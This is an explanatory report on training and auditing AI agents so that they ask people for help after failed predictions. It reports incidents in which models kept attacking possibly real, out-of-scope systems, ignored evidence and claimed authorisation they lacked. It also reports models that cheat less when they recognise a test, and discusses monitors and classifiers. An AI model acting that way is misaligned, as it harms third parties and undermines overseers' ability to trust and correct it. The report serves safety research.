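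Doubt was also not enough to change what the model did. Anthropic replayed moments from the run with altered outputs that made the systems look more real. At one decision point, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet always stopped it from continuing by the same route.

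Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A helper's answer might also become less effective after a few turns, so an agent may need to see it again before each risky step.

Some of the models would have stopped if they had been able to. In one run, an internal Anthropic research model went looking for other targets after finding that its original target had shut down. When Anthropic replayed the run and told the model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, the model always ended the task within four turns of finding the shutdown. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its test after accidentally making the task impossible, but the command to abandon it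 did not work, and the model tried seven more times during the run. No person took part in any of these runs, so they cannot show whether the models would have asked for help if someone had been available.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was within the scope of the exercise. In replays, it questioned this assumption only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of samples, but when asked who had granted the authorisation, it always conceded that it had none. A single question to the organisers could have corrected its mistake about what people had allowed.

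Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. An agent's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of whether it noticed a surprise, and can mislead software as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the reasoning and about 50% without it.

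These incidents show that capable models can disregard strong evidence over a long run, but not how often they do. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no other case as serious, which suggests such serious harm is rare. To estimate how often models ignore surprises, however, Anthropic would have to take only the transcripts in which a model had good evidence that its assumptions were false, and count how many of those show the model ignoring it.

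Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The program running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all three rates. The newer models caused severe harm only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

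Logs of everyday use can show more typical behaviour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, a programming agent. In about 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The table shows the most common reasons for these stops and interruptions, based on separate samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

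| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
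| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic suggests that the model can detect its own uncertainty to some degree, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, could also affect the results. Claude itself classified the sessions and the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. The data cover one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026.

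The study's main limitation as evidence on error-triggered help-seeking is that it measures complexity, not prediction error. A complex task offers more choices from the start, so an agent may ask more questions before anything has gone wrong. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice of approaches, which requires no surprise. Some of the stops for diagnostic information probably followed a failed command or an unexpected result, but the study does not count them. Like the experiments with language-model agents, the study does not show whether a failed prediction makes a request more likely.

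Logs like these also don't directly record when an agent should have asked for help but didn't. If the migration agent deletes a database without asking, the log contains only an ordinary command. When the agent does ask, we can't tell from the log what it would have done without an answer. In a separate article, Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill through its own research from questions of preference that only the user can settle. The published categories do not separate the two, so we can't tell from them how many questions were needless.

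### When people step in

People also watch for errors and step in without being asked. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recorded 20 people who each worked with a web agent on 20 tasks, for *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026). Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, break repetitive loops, handle awkward pages and express preferences they had not thought to mention. For example, someone might ask for toothpaste and specify a brand only after seeing the agent choose another.

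Some participants stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, especially to prevent mistakes they could not undo. They were particularly likely to do this on tasks that earlier errors had already forced them to repeat. They were using past errors much as an agent would if it asked for help more often after its predictions proved wrong.

The participants differed in how they supervised. Guo and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

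- "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves.
- "Hands-on" users stepped in often and regularly exchanged control with the agent.
- "Hands-off" users rarely stepped in.
- "Collaborative" users stepped in briefly and early, then returned control.

The groups average only about five people each, so these types are suggestive at best. But the differences mean one fixed rate of help requests will not suit everyone.

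Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would step in, so that the agent could ask first. Training improved the accuracy of these predictions by 61% to 63%, and users rated agents with the trained models 36.8% more useful. But the models don't predict whether the user's help would improve the result. For example, an agent that learned from a user who never checked its work would stop asking for help, however many errors it made.

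### Approval without attention

A request for approval is useful only if someone reads it. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action. Anthropic found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving every action to watching the agent and intervening when necessary.

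This is plausible, but some users may have grown tired of the prompts, and some may have taken on harder work that needed more correction. The figures do not show how often people approve actions without reading them, because a click looks the same either way. Watching instead of approving is also difficult. Experiments have long found that even motivated people struggle to keep watching for rare events after about half an hour.

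If agents ask for help more often after their predictions prove wrong, the people reviewing the requests may read them less carefully and could end up catching fewer bad actions. In an invented example, an administrator receives 20 requests a day, two of which should be refused, and catches 90% of the bad ones. After several wrong predictions, the agents send 200 requests a day, including four bad ones. If the administrator starts skimming and catches only 40% of those, the number of bad actions caught falls from 1.8 to 1.6 a day on average. Extra requests should therefore go to the actions where a mistake would matter most.

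In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only before those actions would interrupt someone about once in 125 actions. Anthropic argues against rules that require approval for every action. It sells these agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the low rate supports its argument as long as the agent or its software can reliably identify irreversible actions.

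Claude Code's "auto mode" has a rule similar to asking for help after errors. A classifier checks proposed actions that the user has not already allowed and blocks those that look dangerous. If it blocks three in a row, the software prompts the user to approve or deny the action. The rule does not require the agent to acknowledge a problem, which could be useful when a model rationalizes evidence of its mistakes.

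But the rule depends on how well the classifier recognises danger. Anthropic calculates that the classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the 2026 incidents, but only 7% of the internal research model's. If each block were independent, the chance of any three consecutive actions triggering a request would have been 29% for Mythos 5, but only about 0.03% for the research model.

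## Training language-model agents to ask after the right errors

A software rule like the one in Claude Code's auto mode works only if the software detects the problem. Developers can also train the model itself to ask for help at the right moments. Several research groups have done this for tasks with missing information and found that training can improve how agents ask. Teaching an agent to ask because a prediction failed would require different training tasks and a different reward.

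### Hidden gaps in HiL-Bench

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks that an agent can rarely complete without asking questions. Half are software repairs, and half are questions the agent must answer by querying a database. Annotators hid three to five "blockers" in each task, 1,131 in total. A blocker is a necessary fact that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, a task may ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can send questions to a language model that simulates a person and has a list of the blockers. The model gives the answer if a question targets a blocker, and otherwise returns "irrelevant question".

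Most blockers become apparent only as the agent works. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description. HiL-Bench is therefore more like the migration example than like Matsnev's tests, whose tasks were vague from the start.

The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers it asks about:

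Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has four blockers, and the agent asks five questions, three of which uncover different blockers. Precision is 60%, recall is 75% and Ask-F1 is 67%. An agent that asks about everything scores badly. If it needs 50 questions to uncover four of five blockers, its recall is 80% but its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for database tasks and the second for software tasks. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

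| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 22% / 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 32% / 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 44% / 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 58% / 30% |

The GPT models asked few questions, and just over half were relevant. Claude asked more, but only 26% of its questions on software tasks addressed a blocker. Trinh and colleagues also examined 20 database failures in which Claude had pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of them, Claude submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong, although it could have asked for help.

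Newer models do much better on the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Muse Wonder 1.0, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced in October, has the top score of 80%. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77%, Grok 4.7 76%, GPT 6 Astra 65% and Claude Opus 4.6 38%. These appear to be pass rates, but they are not comparable with the paper's, where Opus 4.6 passed 24% of all tasks. Some of the improvement within the leaderboard may not carry over to new work, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public and developers could have trained on them.

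Trinh and colleagues also tested whether training could improve an agent's questions. They trained Qwen3 32B, an older open model, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. They ran the training separately for database and software tasks, with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks in each domain. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted an unresolved blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. It also received a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had uncovered.

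Precision, recall and pass rates all rose on the test tasks in both domains. A model trained in one domain also improved in the other, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. This is possible, but both domains use the same simulated person and the same kinds of blocker. Every task also has at least three blockers, so the model never saw a task on which it should have asked nothing, and it may have learned to assume that something is always missing.

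### How a reward sets the threshold for asking

The HiL-Bench reward encourages speculative questions. In a task with four blockers, an agent gains 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end for uncovering a new one, but loses only 0.1 for an irrelevant question. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of uncovering a new blocker. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task.

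He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, use a reward that depends on whether the agent needed to ask. Their simulated robot helps simulated people at home over several days, and it can ask what they want before it acts. If *c* is the price of a question, the robot earns:

| | Robot needed to ask | Robot did not need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | 1 − *c* | −*c* |
| Acts alone | −1 | 1 |

Let *n* be the probability that the robot needs to ask. On average, asking earns *n*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *n*)*c* = *n* − *c*, and acting alone earns (1 − *n*) − *n* = 1 − 2*n*. Asking pays when *n* − *c* > 1 − 2*n*, which means

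*n* > (1 + *c*) / 3.

| Price of a question, *c* | Probability of need above which asking pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | Never |

Even with no penalty for asking, a robot earns more reward by asking only if the probability that it needs help is above a third, because asking needlessly gives up the reward of 1 for acting correctly alone. This threshold is far too high for deletions, where a 5% risk may be enough reason to ask. To lower it, developers would also have to increase the penalty for errors. If a wrong action earned −*L* instead of −1, the threshold would be (1 + *c*) / (2 + *L*). With *c* at 0.1 and *L* at 20, the threshold would be 5%.

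He and colleagues also trained a version based on learning to defer, whose loss function favours asking when the chance of an error exceeds the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for an error. With penalties of 3 and 10, this gives the 30% threshold in the worked example. Both trained versions were accurate without asking especially often. But the robot had a daily limit on questions, so it could not ask about a surprise late in the day if it had already reached the limit.

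Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) rewarded asking more directly in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*. They removed a key quantity from simple mathematics problems and trained small models to ask for it. A correct final answer earned 1 point. Asking for information added 0.5 points if the problem was incomplete, even if the final answer was wrong, and subtracted 0.5 if the problem was complete. Without such a bonus, a model that almost never asks has little chance to learn that asking helps.

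After supervised training and reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on incomplete problems in reasoning mode rose from 0.15% to 74%. The model asked for help on 97% of these problems, but also on 5.9% of complete ones, up from zero. Needless requests could matter more in real use, where most problems are complete. If 5% of problems were incomplete, the model would make about 4.9 justified requests and 5.6 needless ones per 100 problems.

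*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) sets a target for reliability instead of a penalty for errors. A small model answers a question, and GPT-4o checks the answer and offers its own. A learned policy can accept either answer or start another round. It gives each option a probability and keeps all those above a threshold, so it may return several answers. During training, the threshold rises after a hit and falls after a miss, which lets in more options. A miss occurs when the final set leaves out the right answer even though some sequence of choices would have produced it.

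The policy and the threshold change together during training, so the policy learns to keep costs down at the level of caution the target requires. In one test with a 90% target, this method reached 90.2% coverage, and the calls to GPT-4o cost 6.6 cents in total. When the policy was trained first and the threshold set afterwards, the calls cost 7.8 cents for nearly the same coverage. However, Si and colleagues fix the threshold on separate data after training, so the finished agent, unlike one using adaptive conformal inference, does not become more cautious after a miss.

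### What these rewards leave out

HiL-Bench, PACT and the problems from Wang and colleagues teach an agent to ask when information is missing. An agent whose prediction has just failed had information and relied on it. It has to judge whether its understanding of the world is still accurate, and asking for help is only one possible response.

HiL-Bench's contradictory blockers come closest to this situation, but the agent should ask about all of them. In PACT, the person or the home can change from day to day, and the robot keeps a record of how its earlier help turned out, so it could learn to ask more after mistakes. He and colleagues do not report whether it does. Si and colleagues adjust caution after misses, but only during training. None of these training sets deliberately mixes errors that signal a change with errors that are only noise, so an agent has little chance to learn to tell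 them apart.

### A proposed training set

The following design is a proposal, not an established method. Before each consequential action, the agent would state a prediction that software can check. The migration agent might give a 90% chance that the new table will have between 9,950 and 10,050 rows. The software would record the prediction, run the action and show the agent its prediction alongside the result. The agent would not have to notice any mismatch by itself, which the agents in Engländer and colleagues' experiments often failed to do.

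Episodes would begin with the same surprise but have different causes. In this example, the agent always finds 7,200 rows after the first copy.

| Hidden cause | What further evidence shows | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| A dropped connection cut the copy short | A second copy has 10,000 rows | Continue |
| The company archived closed accounts and logged the move | The log explains the gap | Correct the expected count and continue |
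| The company archived them without logging the move | A second copy also has 7,200 rows, and the log shows nothing | Ask the administrator |
| The same, but the administrator has not heard about it | The administrator cannot explain the gap | Leave both databases alone |

An agent that always asked after a surprise, or never asked, could not do well on all four. Many other episodes should contain no surprise, and the tasks should vary widely so that the agent does not learn only about row counts.

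The reward would depend on the result, minus penalties for requests and tests. As in the worked example, the agent would lose 10 units for an error, 3 for a request and 1 for a test. It would get no lasting bonus for asking. A bonus of 2 units for each request after an error would cut the net penalty for a request from 3 units to 1 and the threshold for asking from 30% to 10%. The agent would then ask after every error, because a single error raises the risk to 22%. If the agent needs a bonus at the start of training, as Wang and colleagues' small models did, developers could remove it once the agent has begun to ask.

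The share of training episodes with a hidden change also affects when the agent asks for help. Developers might put a change in half of them to give the agent more practice, even though only 5% of real jobs contain one. The agent would then learn that its first action has a 35% chance of going wrong instead of 12.5%, and it would ask before anything had happened. Developers can restore the 5% rate by giving each episode with a change a tenth of its normal weight in training and each episode without one 1.9 times its normal weight.

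Simulated tasks also let the software return to the moment when the agent asked for help and rerun the task from there without help, which shows whether the help improved the result. This takes extra computation, but it gives the agent much clearer feedback than the final result of one long run.

Engländer and colleagues' extra training did not make agents use what the agents had found, which is a reason for caution. It might work better to have agents write down their predictions and to penalize them for ignoring predictions that fail, but only an experiment could show whether it does.

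### How the training could go wrong

An agent can avoid failed predictions by making them vague. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, discourages this because the agent gets its best average score by stating the probability it actually believes. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If the agent believes there is a 90% chance that the row count will fall within the expected range, it can expect its best score from stating 90%.

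| Stated probability | Loss if the count is in range | Loss if it is not | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

Hedging at 50% nearly triples the average loss compared with reporting an honest probability, and claiming certainty also does slightly worse. But the Brier score does not prevent an agent from choosing an empty prediction, such as a 100% chance that the table will contain at least one row, so the software should choose what the agent has to predict, such as the row count or the files a command will change.

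If the agent chooses its own range, the interval score can penalise it for choosing a wide one. For a 90% range, the loss is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. A range from 9,950 to 10,050 has a loss of 100 if it contains the count, and 300 if the count is 9,940. A range from 0 to 20,000 would almost always contain the count, but its loss is always at least 20,000.

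Scoring predictions creates a different problem, because an agent can improve its score by avoiding actions with uncertain results, which are often the most informative. In the worked example, testing after one error has an expected loss of 2 units, compared with 2.2 for carrying on. But testing requires two uncertain predictions, one about the test and one about the next action, while carrying on requires only one. Even with honest probabilities, the agent's average Brier loss is 0.27 if it tests and 0.17 if it carries on. If the penalty for each point of Brier loss is more than about 2 units, the agent does better overall by skipping the test.

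Developers can prevent this by keeping the two rewards separate. The agent would choose an action first and then predict its result. The prediction score would train only the prediction, while the task outcome would train the choice of action.

If human or automated graders favour agents that look careful, an agent could also learn to ask after every error and ignore the answers. If the bonus for asking after an error is larger than the penalty for a request, it could even gain reward by making a wrong prediction about something harmless and then asking about it. HiL-Bench's precision score penalises irrelevant questions, but an agent can ask a relevant question and still not use the answer. Penalising every request and rewarding only better results removes most of this incentive. Developers should also test the agent with helpers it did not encounter in training, in case it has learned only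 what satisfies one simulated person.

Finally, an agent may stay overly cautious long after a single error. Suppose the agent has 20 actions left after the first error in the worked example, and one answer would let it correct its model for all of them.

| Policy after one error | Expected loss over 20 actions |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 44 |
| Ask before every action | 60 |
| Ask once, then act alone | 23 |

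Constant asking is worse than never asking, but an agent may not learn this if its training episodes end soon after the first error. Episodes should continue long enough for the agent to experience the consequences of asking too often. The agent should also keep making predictions while it has help, so that it can gather evidence that its model works again. A strict limit on requests, as in PACT, would also reduce excessive asking, but it could leave the agent without help when the world changes a second time.

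### Trained habits and software rules

Even a well-trained agent might explain away a failed prediction, as Claude Mythos 5 did with evidence that it was attacking real systems. A rule in the surrounding software can compare the recorded prediction with the result no matter how the agent interprets it. Developers can inspect and change the rule without retraining the model, and some rules, such as SOS, come with a guarantee. But a simple count of errors cannot show whether an error matters for the next action or whether the administrator is likely to know the answer.

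The available comparisons favour learned decisions when conditions are stable. In Si and colleagues' test, a rule with fixed thresholds on uncertainty cost 9.2 cents, compared with 6.6 for the learned policy, though the rule's coverage was slightly higher, at 92.3%. Prompting GPT-4o to make the decisions cost 18.7 cents and reached only 78% coverage, partly because it had to choose a single answer while the learned policy returned 2.35 answers on average. In PACT, the robot asked most often when a prompt with two examples guided its decisions, and the trained versions balanced accuracy and questions better. Neither study tested a trained policy on a kind of change absent from its training. A rule that counts failed predictions would still work in that case, as long as the software could observe the results.

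Training and software rules work best together. Training can teach the agent to judge whether a test or a question would help, and software can enforce a minimum level of caution. For example, if three of five predictions fail, the software could block deletions until a person replies. This would give the agent a reason to make vague predictions to avoid the block, so it is especially important that the software sets what the agent must predict.

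Developers also have to decide whether to train the agent with the rule in place. Si and colleagues' results suggest that this is more efficient than adding a threshold afterwards. But an agent that always trains with the rule may rely on it for every request for help. Switching the rule off in some episodes would give the agent a reason to ask on its own.

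## Auditing whether an agent's requests follow its errors

Training can make an agent ask for help more often without making its requests depend on its errors. An auditor can tell the difference by adding surprises to test tasks and comparing what the agent does with and without them. If the surrounding software has a rule that forces requests, the auditor should also run the tests with that rule switched off.

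### What an auditor would measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Response | The request rate after a planted surprise, minus the rate at the same point without one |
| Dose | How much the response grows as surprises become larger or more numerous |
| Recovery | How many correct predictions it takes for half of the extra requests to disappear |
| Missed help | Of the cases where help would improve the result, the share in which the agent acts alone |
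| Needless requests | Of the agent's requests, the share whose answers do not improve the result |

An agent can respond strongly to surprises and still choose poorly when to ask for help. Suppose help would improve the result in 40 of 100 runs that contain a surprise. The agent asks in 25 of the 100, and the answer improves 20 of those. Without the surprise, it asks in 10 of 100 runs, so it clearly responds to surprises. But it missed half its chances to get useful help, and a fifth of its requests were needless. Ask-F1 measures something similar to these two rates, but it cannot show whether an error prompted the question.

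The auditor needs to compare the agent's dose curve with the one the expected-cost rule gives for the same tasks, because more requests after a larger surprise are not always better. In the earlier worked example, the agent should ask after two errors but not after one, so the ideal curve for that task is a single step. Over many tasks with different stakes, the steps would average out to a gradual rise.

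The auditor also needs a comparison to explain why an agent's extra requests stop. The agent's predictions may have started to hold again, or it may have forgotten the surprise. The auditor can test this by letting predictions keep failing in half of the runs. If the extra requests fade equally fast in both halves, the agent is probably forgetting.

### A three-arm experiment

The following experiment is a proposal. The migration agent copies the customer table, expecting 10,000 rows and a ten-minute wait, and its next planned action is to delete the old database. An administrator is available in every run. The runs differ only in what the agent observes:

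- In the control arm, the copy takes ten minutes and has 10,000 rows.
- In the noise arm, the copy has 10,000 rows but takes 40 minutes, because another job is using the server.
- In the surprise arm, the copy takes ten minutes and has 7,200 rows. The company archived its closed accounts without logging the move, so only the administrator can explain the gap.

The auditor counts the runs in which the agent makes a request within its next five actions. The window is fixed because surprises tend to lengthen runs, and a longer run gives the agent more chances to ask. The auditor should also record whether the agent postpones the deletion, since postponing it narrows the agent's autonomy even if the agent asks nobody.

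Three invented agents show why the noise arm is necessary.

| Agent | Control | Noise | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores surprises | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Gets nervous after anything unusual | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Responds to errors that affect the next action | 10% | 10% | 25% |

Without the noise arm, the nervous agent and the one with good judgement would have identical results. But the delay has to be about as unexpected as the missing rows. If the noise were a gap of 30 rows, an agent might ignore it only because it was small, and the comparison would test sensitivity to size instead of judgement about relevance.

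The number of runs depends on the difference the auditor wants to detect. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the request rates in two arms. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false positive, each arm needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

For a rise from 10% to 25%, this is 7.84 × 0.2775 / 0.0225, or about 97 runs per arm. A slightly more exact formula gives 100. That is enough to detect the rise, but the margin of error on a 15-point difference would still be about 10 points either way. Mild nervousness is harder to detect. If the agent asked in 15% of noise runs, the auditor would need 250 runs per arm to distinguish that rate from 25%, and nearly 700 to distinguish it from the control arm's 10%.

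These figures assume independent runs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating repeated runs of one task as new cases. If an auditor ran ten tasks ten times each, and the agent always behaved the same way on a given task, the 100 runs would contain only ten independent observations. A better design uses 100 different tasks and runs each once in every arm. Using the same tasks in every arm can also reduce the number needed, to about 50 if the agent makes a request with the surprise on every task where it makes one without it.

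### Measuring prediction error in a language-model agent

A planted event may not surprise the agent. If the migration agent has read the copying script and worked out that the script skips closed accounts, it may have expected 7,200 rows. The auditor therefore needs a record of what the agent expected.

An auditor can log the agent's predictions before it acts, as in the proposed training set. The auditor then knows what the agent claimed to expect and when an observation contradicted it. But asking for predictions could make the agent more attentive, as a well-timed question did for Engländer and colleagues' agents. The auditor can reduce this problem by copying the agent just before the action and asking only the copy, so that the original continues without seeing the question. The copy's answer may still differ from the expectation that guides the original, and the answer covers only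 the facts the auditor thought to ask about.

The alternative is to infer what the agent believes from the record of its run. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, a paper for a conference in May 2027, do this with a fixed procedure that turns the history up to step *t* into an implied state of the world, *z*_t. A separate procedure builds the true state, *z**_t, from sources such as the simulator or database. Each state has up to seven components, including progress on the task, beliefs about the environment and the current plan. The error is

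*e*_t = √(Σ_k ω_k ‖*z*_t^(k) − *z**_t^(k)‖²),

where *k* numbers the components and the weights ω_k add up to one.

Suppose the copy did lose customers. The migration agent believes it has copied all of them and finished three of its four steps, but it has copied 72% and finished two steps. With equal weights, the error is √(0.5 × 0.28² + 0.5 × 0.25²), or about 0.27.

Song and Cai also score each action 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is invalid, then subtract the accuracy of the agent's implied state, 1 − *e*_t. A large gap means the agent is taking valid actions while badly wrong about the overall situation. On a set of general research questions, the gap reached 0.857 at the steps where agents drew intermediate conclusions. Since validity cannot exceed 1, the average accuracy at those steps was at most 0.143. A monitor that checked only whether each command was allowed would miss this kind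 of failure.

This method does not interrupt the agent, but it requires knowing the true state, which a benchmark can supply and a real company often can't. It also measures false beliefs, which are slightly different from prediction errors. An agent can be wrong about the customer table for an hour before it observes anything that contradicts its belief, and until then it has no reason to ask. The auditor therefore has to record separately when the contrary evidence appeared. If the agent writes little about its beliefs, the auditor also has less to compare with the true state.

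Song and Cai's results also give a reason for caution about planted surprises. In simulated customer-service tasks, errors came in clusters, which is necessary if past errors are to be a reason for asking for help. But early signs of trouble predicted later failure with an AUROC of only 0.616. Task difficulty predicted failure about as well, and combining the two helped little. Trouble that the researchers injected into a controlled puzzle, however, predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979. An agent could therefore pass an audit that uses obvious planted surprises and still respond poorly to the weaker signs that occur naturally.

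### Monitoring after release

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing before deployment, monitoring during use and investigating incidents. An audit before deployment can't establish how an agent will behave after its tools, users or surroundings change, so checks have to continue during use.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. An auditor who ran a new test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would probably get at least one within 20 weeks. Some tests limit the overall chance of a false alarm however often the auditor checks. Suppose the limit on missed help is 10%, and the auditor reviews a series of cases in which help would have improved the result. The auditor starts with a score of 1, multiplying it by 2.8 whenever the agent acted alone and by 0.8 whenever it asked. If the agent misses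 exactly 10% of cases, the average multiplier is (0.1 × 2.8) + (0.9 × 0.8) = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%.

If the rate of missed help rose to 30%, the score would take roughly 20 cases to reach 20, and if it rose to 20%, about 110 cases. A good record makes the test slow to react, as it did for the agent in the worked example. After 20 cases without a miss, the score is about 0.01, and it would take eight misses in a row to raise the alarm. To limit this, the auditor can start a fresh score each month and raise the alarm level to 240, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm over 12 monthly scores at 5%.

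Developers can also put a statistical limit on individual decisions. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) have three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system looks up the most similar debates in its records and calculates how often the leading answer was right. It then subtracts allowances for sampling error and for differences between those debates and the current one. The system answers once the resulting figure is above a threshold, and defers to a person if the figure is still too low after the last round.

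For example, suppose the developer will tolerate wrong unaided answers on 20% of questions. The system reserves 3 points for statistical failure and 2 for information lost in summarising the debate, which leaves 15 and sets the threshold at 85%. If the leading answer was right in 97% of 512 similar debates, subtracting 2 points for differences and 7.6 for sampling gives a bound of 87.4%, which is above the threshold, so the system answers. Even a perfect record over 512 debates, with no allowance for differences, would give a bound of only 92.4%. With these settings, the system could therefore never act alone under a tolerance below about 12.7%, which is far too loose for deletions.

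In practice the bound was very cautious. On the benchmarks where the system acted alone, its wrong answers used only 9% to 12% of the tolerance. It answered up to 84% of questions itself, with up to 96% accuracy. On harder benchmarks it mostly deferred. The bound covers all four rounds of a debate at once, but it does not cover months of use, because it assumes that new questions resemble the recorded ones. A developer could add the number of recent prediction errors to the summary of each case, so that the system compared agents with similar numbers of recent errors. This would require more data. Under the paper's assumptions, halving the gap between the bound and the true reliability takes about 16 times as many records when two numbers describe each case, and 32 times as many with three.

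READY, a framework from Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI, tests whether an agent and its human reviewers are reliable enough together. The developer uses one set of cases to choose the policy that meets a target with the least human review, then freezes it and tests it on separate cases. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval clears the target. In a test on 750 questions about patients' records, GPT-5.4 alone was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 alone 72.5%. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet's stated confidence was more useful for choosing which cases to review. Both review rates assume that reviewers resolve 90% of the cases they receive.

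That test used confidence after the work was finished, so Chatrath and colleagues could replay saved runs under many different thresholds. Qualifying an error-triggered policy takes more work, because the administrator's answer changes what the agent does next and the developer has to run the agent again under each candidate policy. READY also calls for new runs whenever the agent, its tools or the kinds of cases change materially. A company could detect such a change from a rising rate of failed predictions, so it has a reason to count those failures even if no single one justifies a request.

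### When nobody asked for help

All these methods depend on knowing whether help was necessary. In a test environment, the auditor can find out by rerunning the task with help. Logs from real use don't include this comparison and may not even show whether the unaided action succeeded.

Random requests can fill part of the gap, as they do in SOS. Reviewers can also examine a random sample of unaided actions afterwards. If they check 100 out of 10,000 and find three in which help would have improved the result, the best estimate for the whole set is 300, but the true number could plausibly be from about 60 to 850. Reviewers can learn more from the same number of checks by oversampling actions that follow failed predictions, then giving each of those actions less weight in the total. They shouldn't sample only those actions, because they would then miss every case in which the agent was wrong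 but observed nothing unusual.

### Models that recognise the test

An agent may ask for help in an audit because it has guessed what the auditor wants. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in real use. The tests were unusually similar to the experiment proposed here: in each long task, an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved the rate substantially in the other.

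An early result for Claude Fable 5.2 fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The added line revealed that the task was a test and also something about the test's purpose. This was a quick experiment on a single artificial task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

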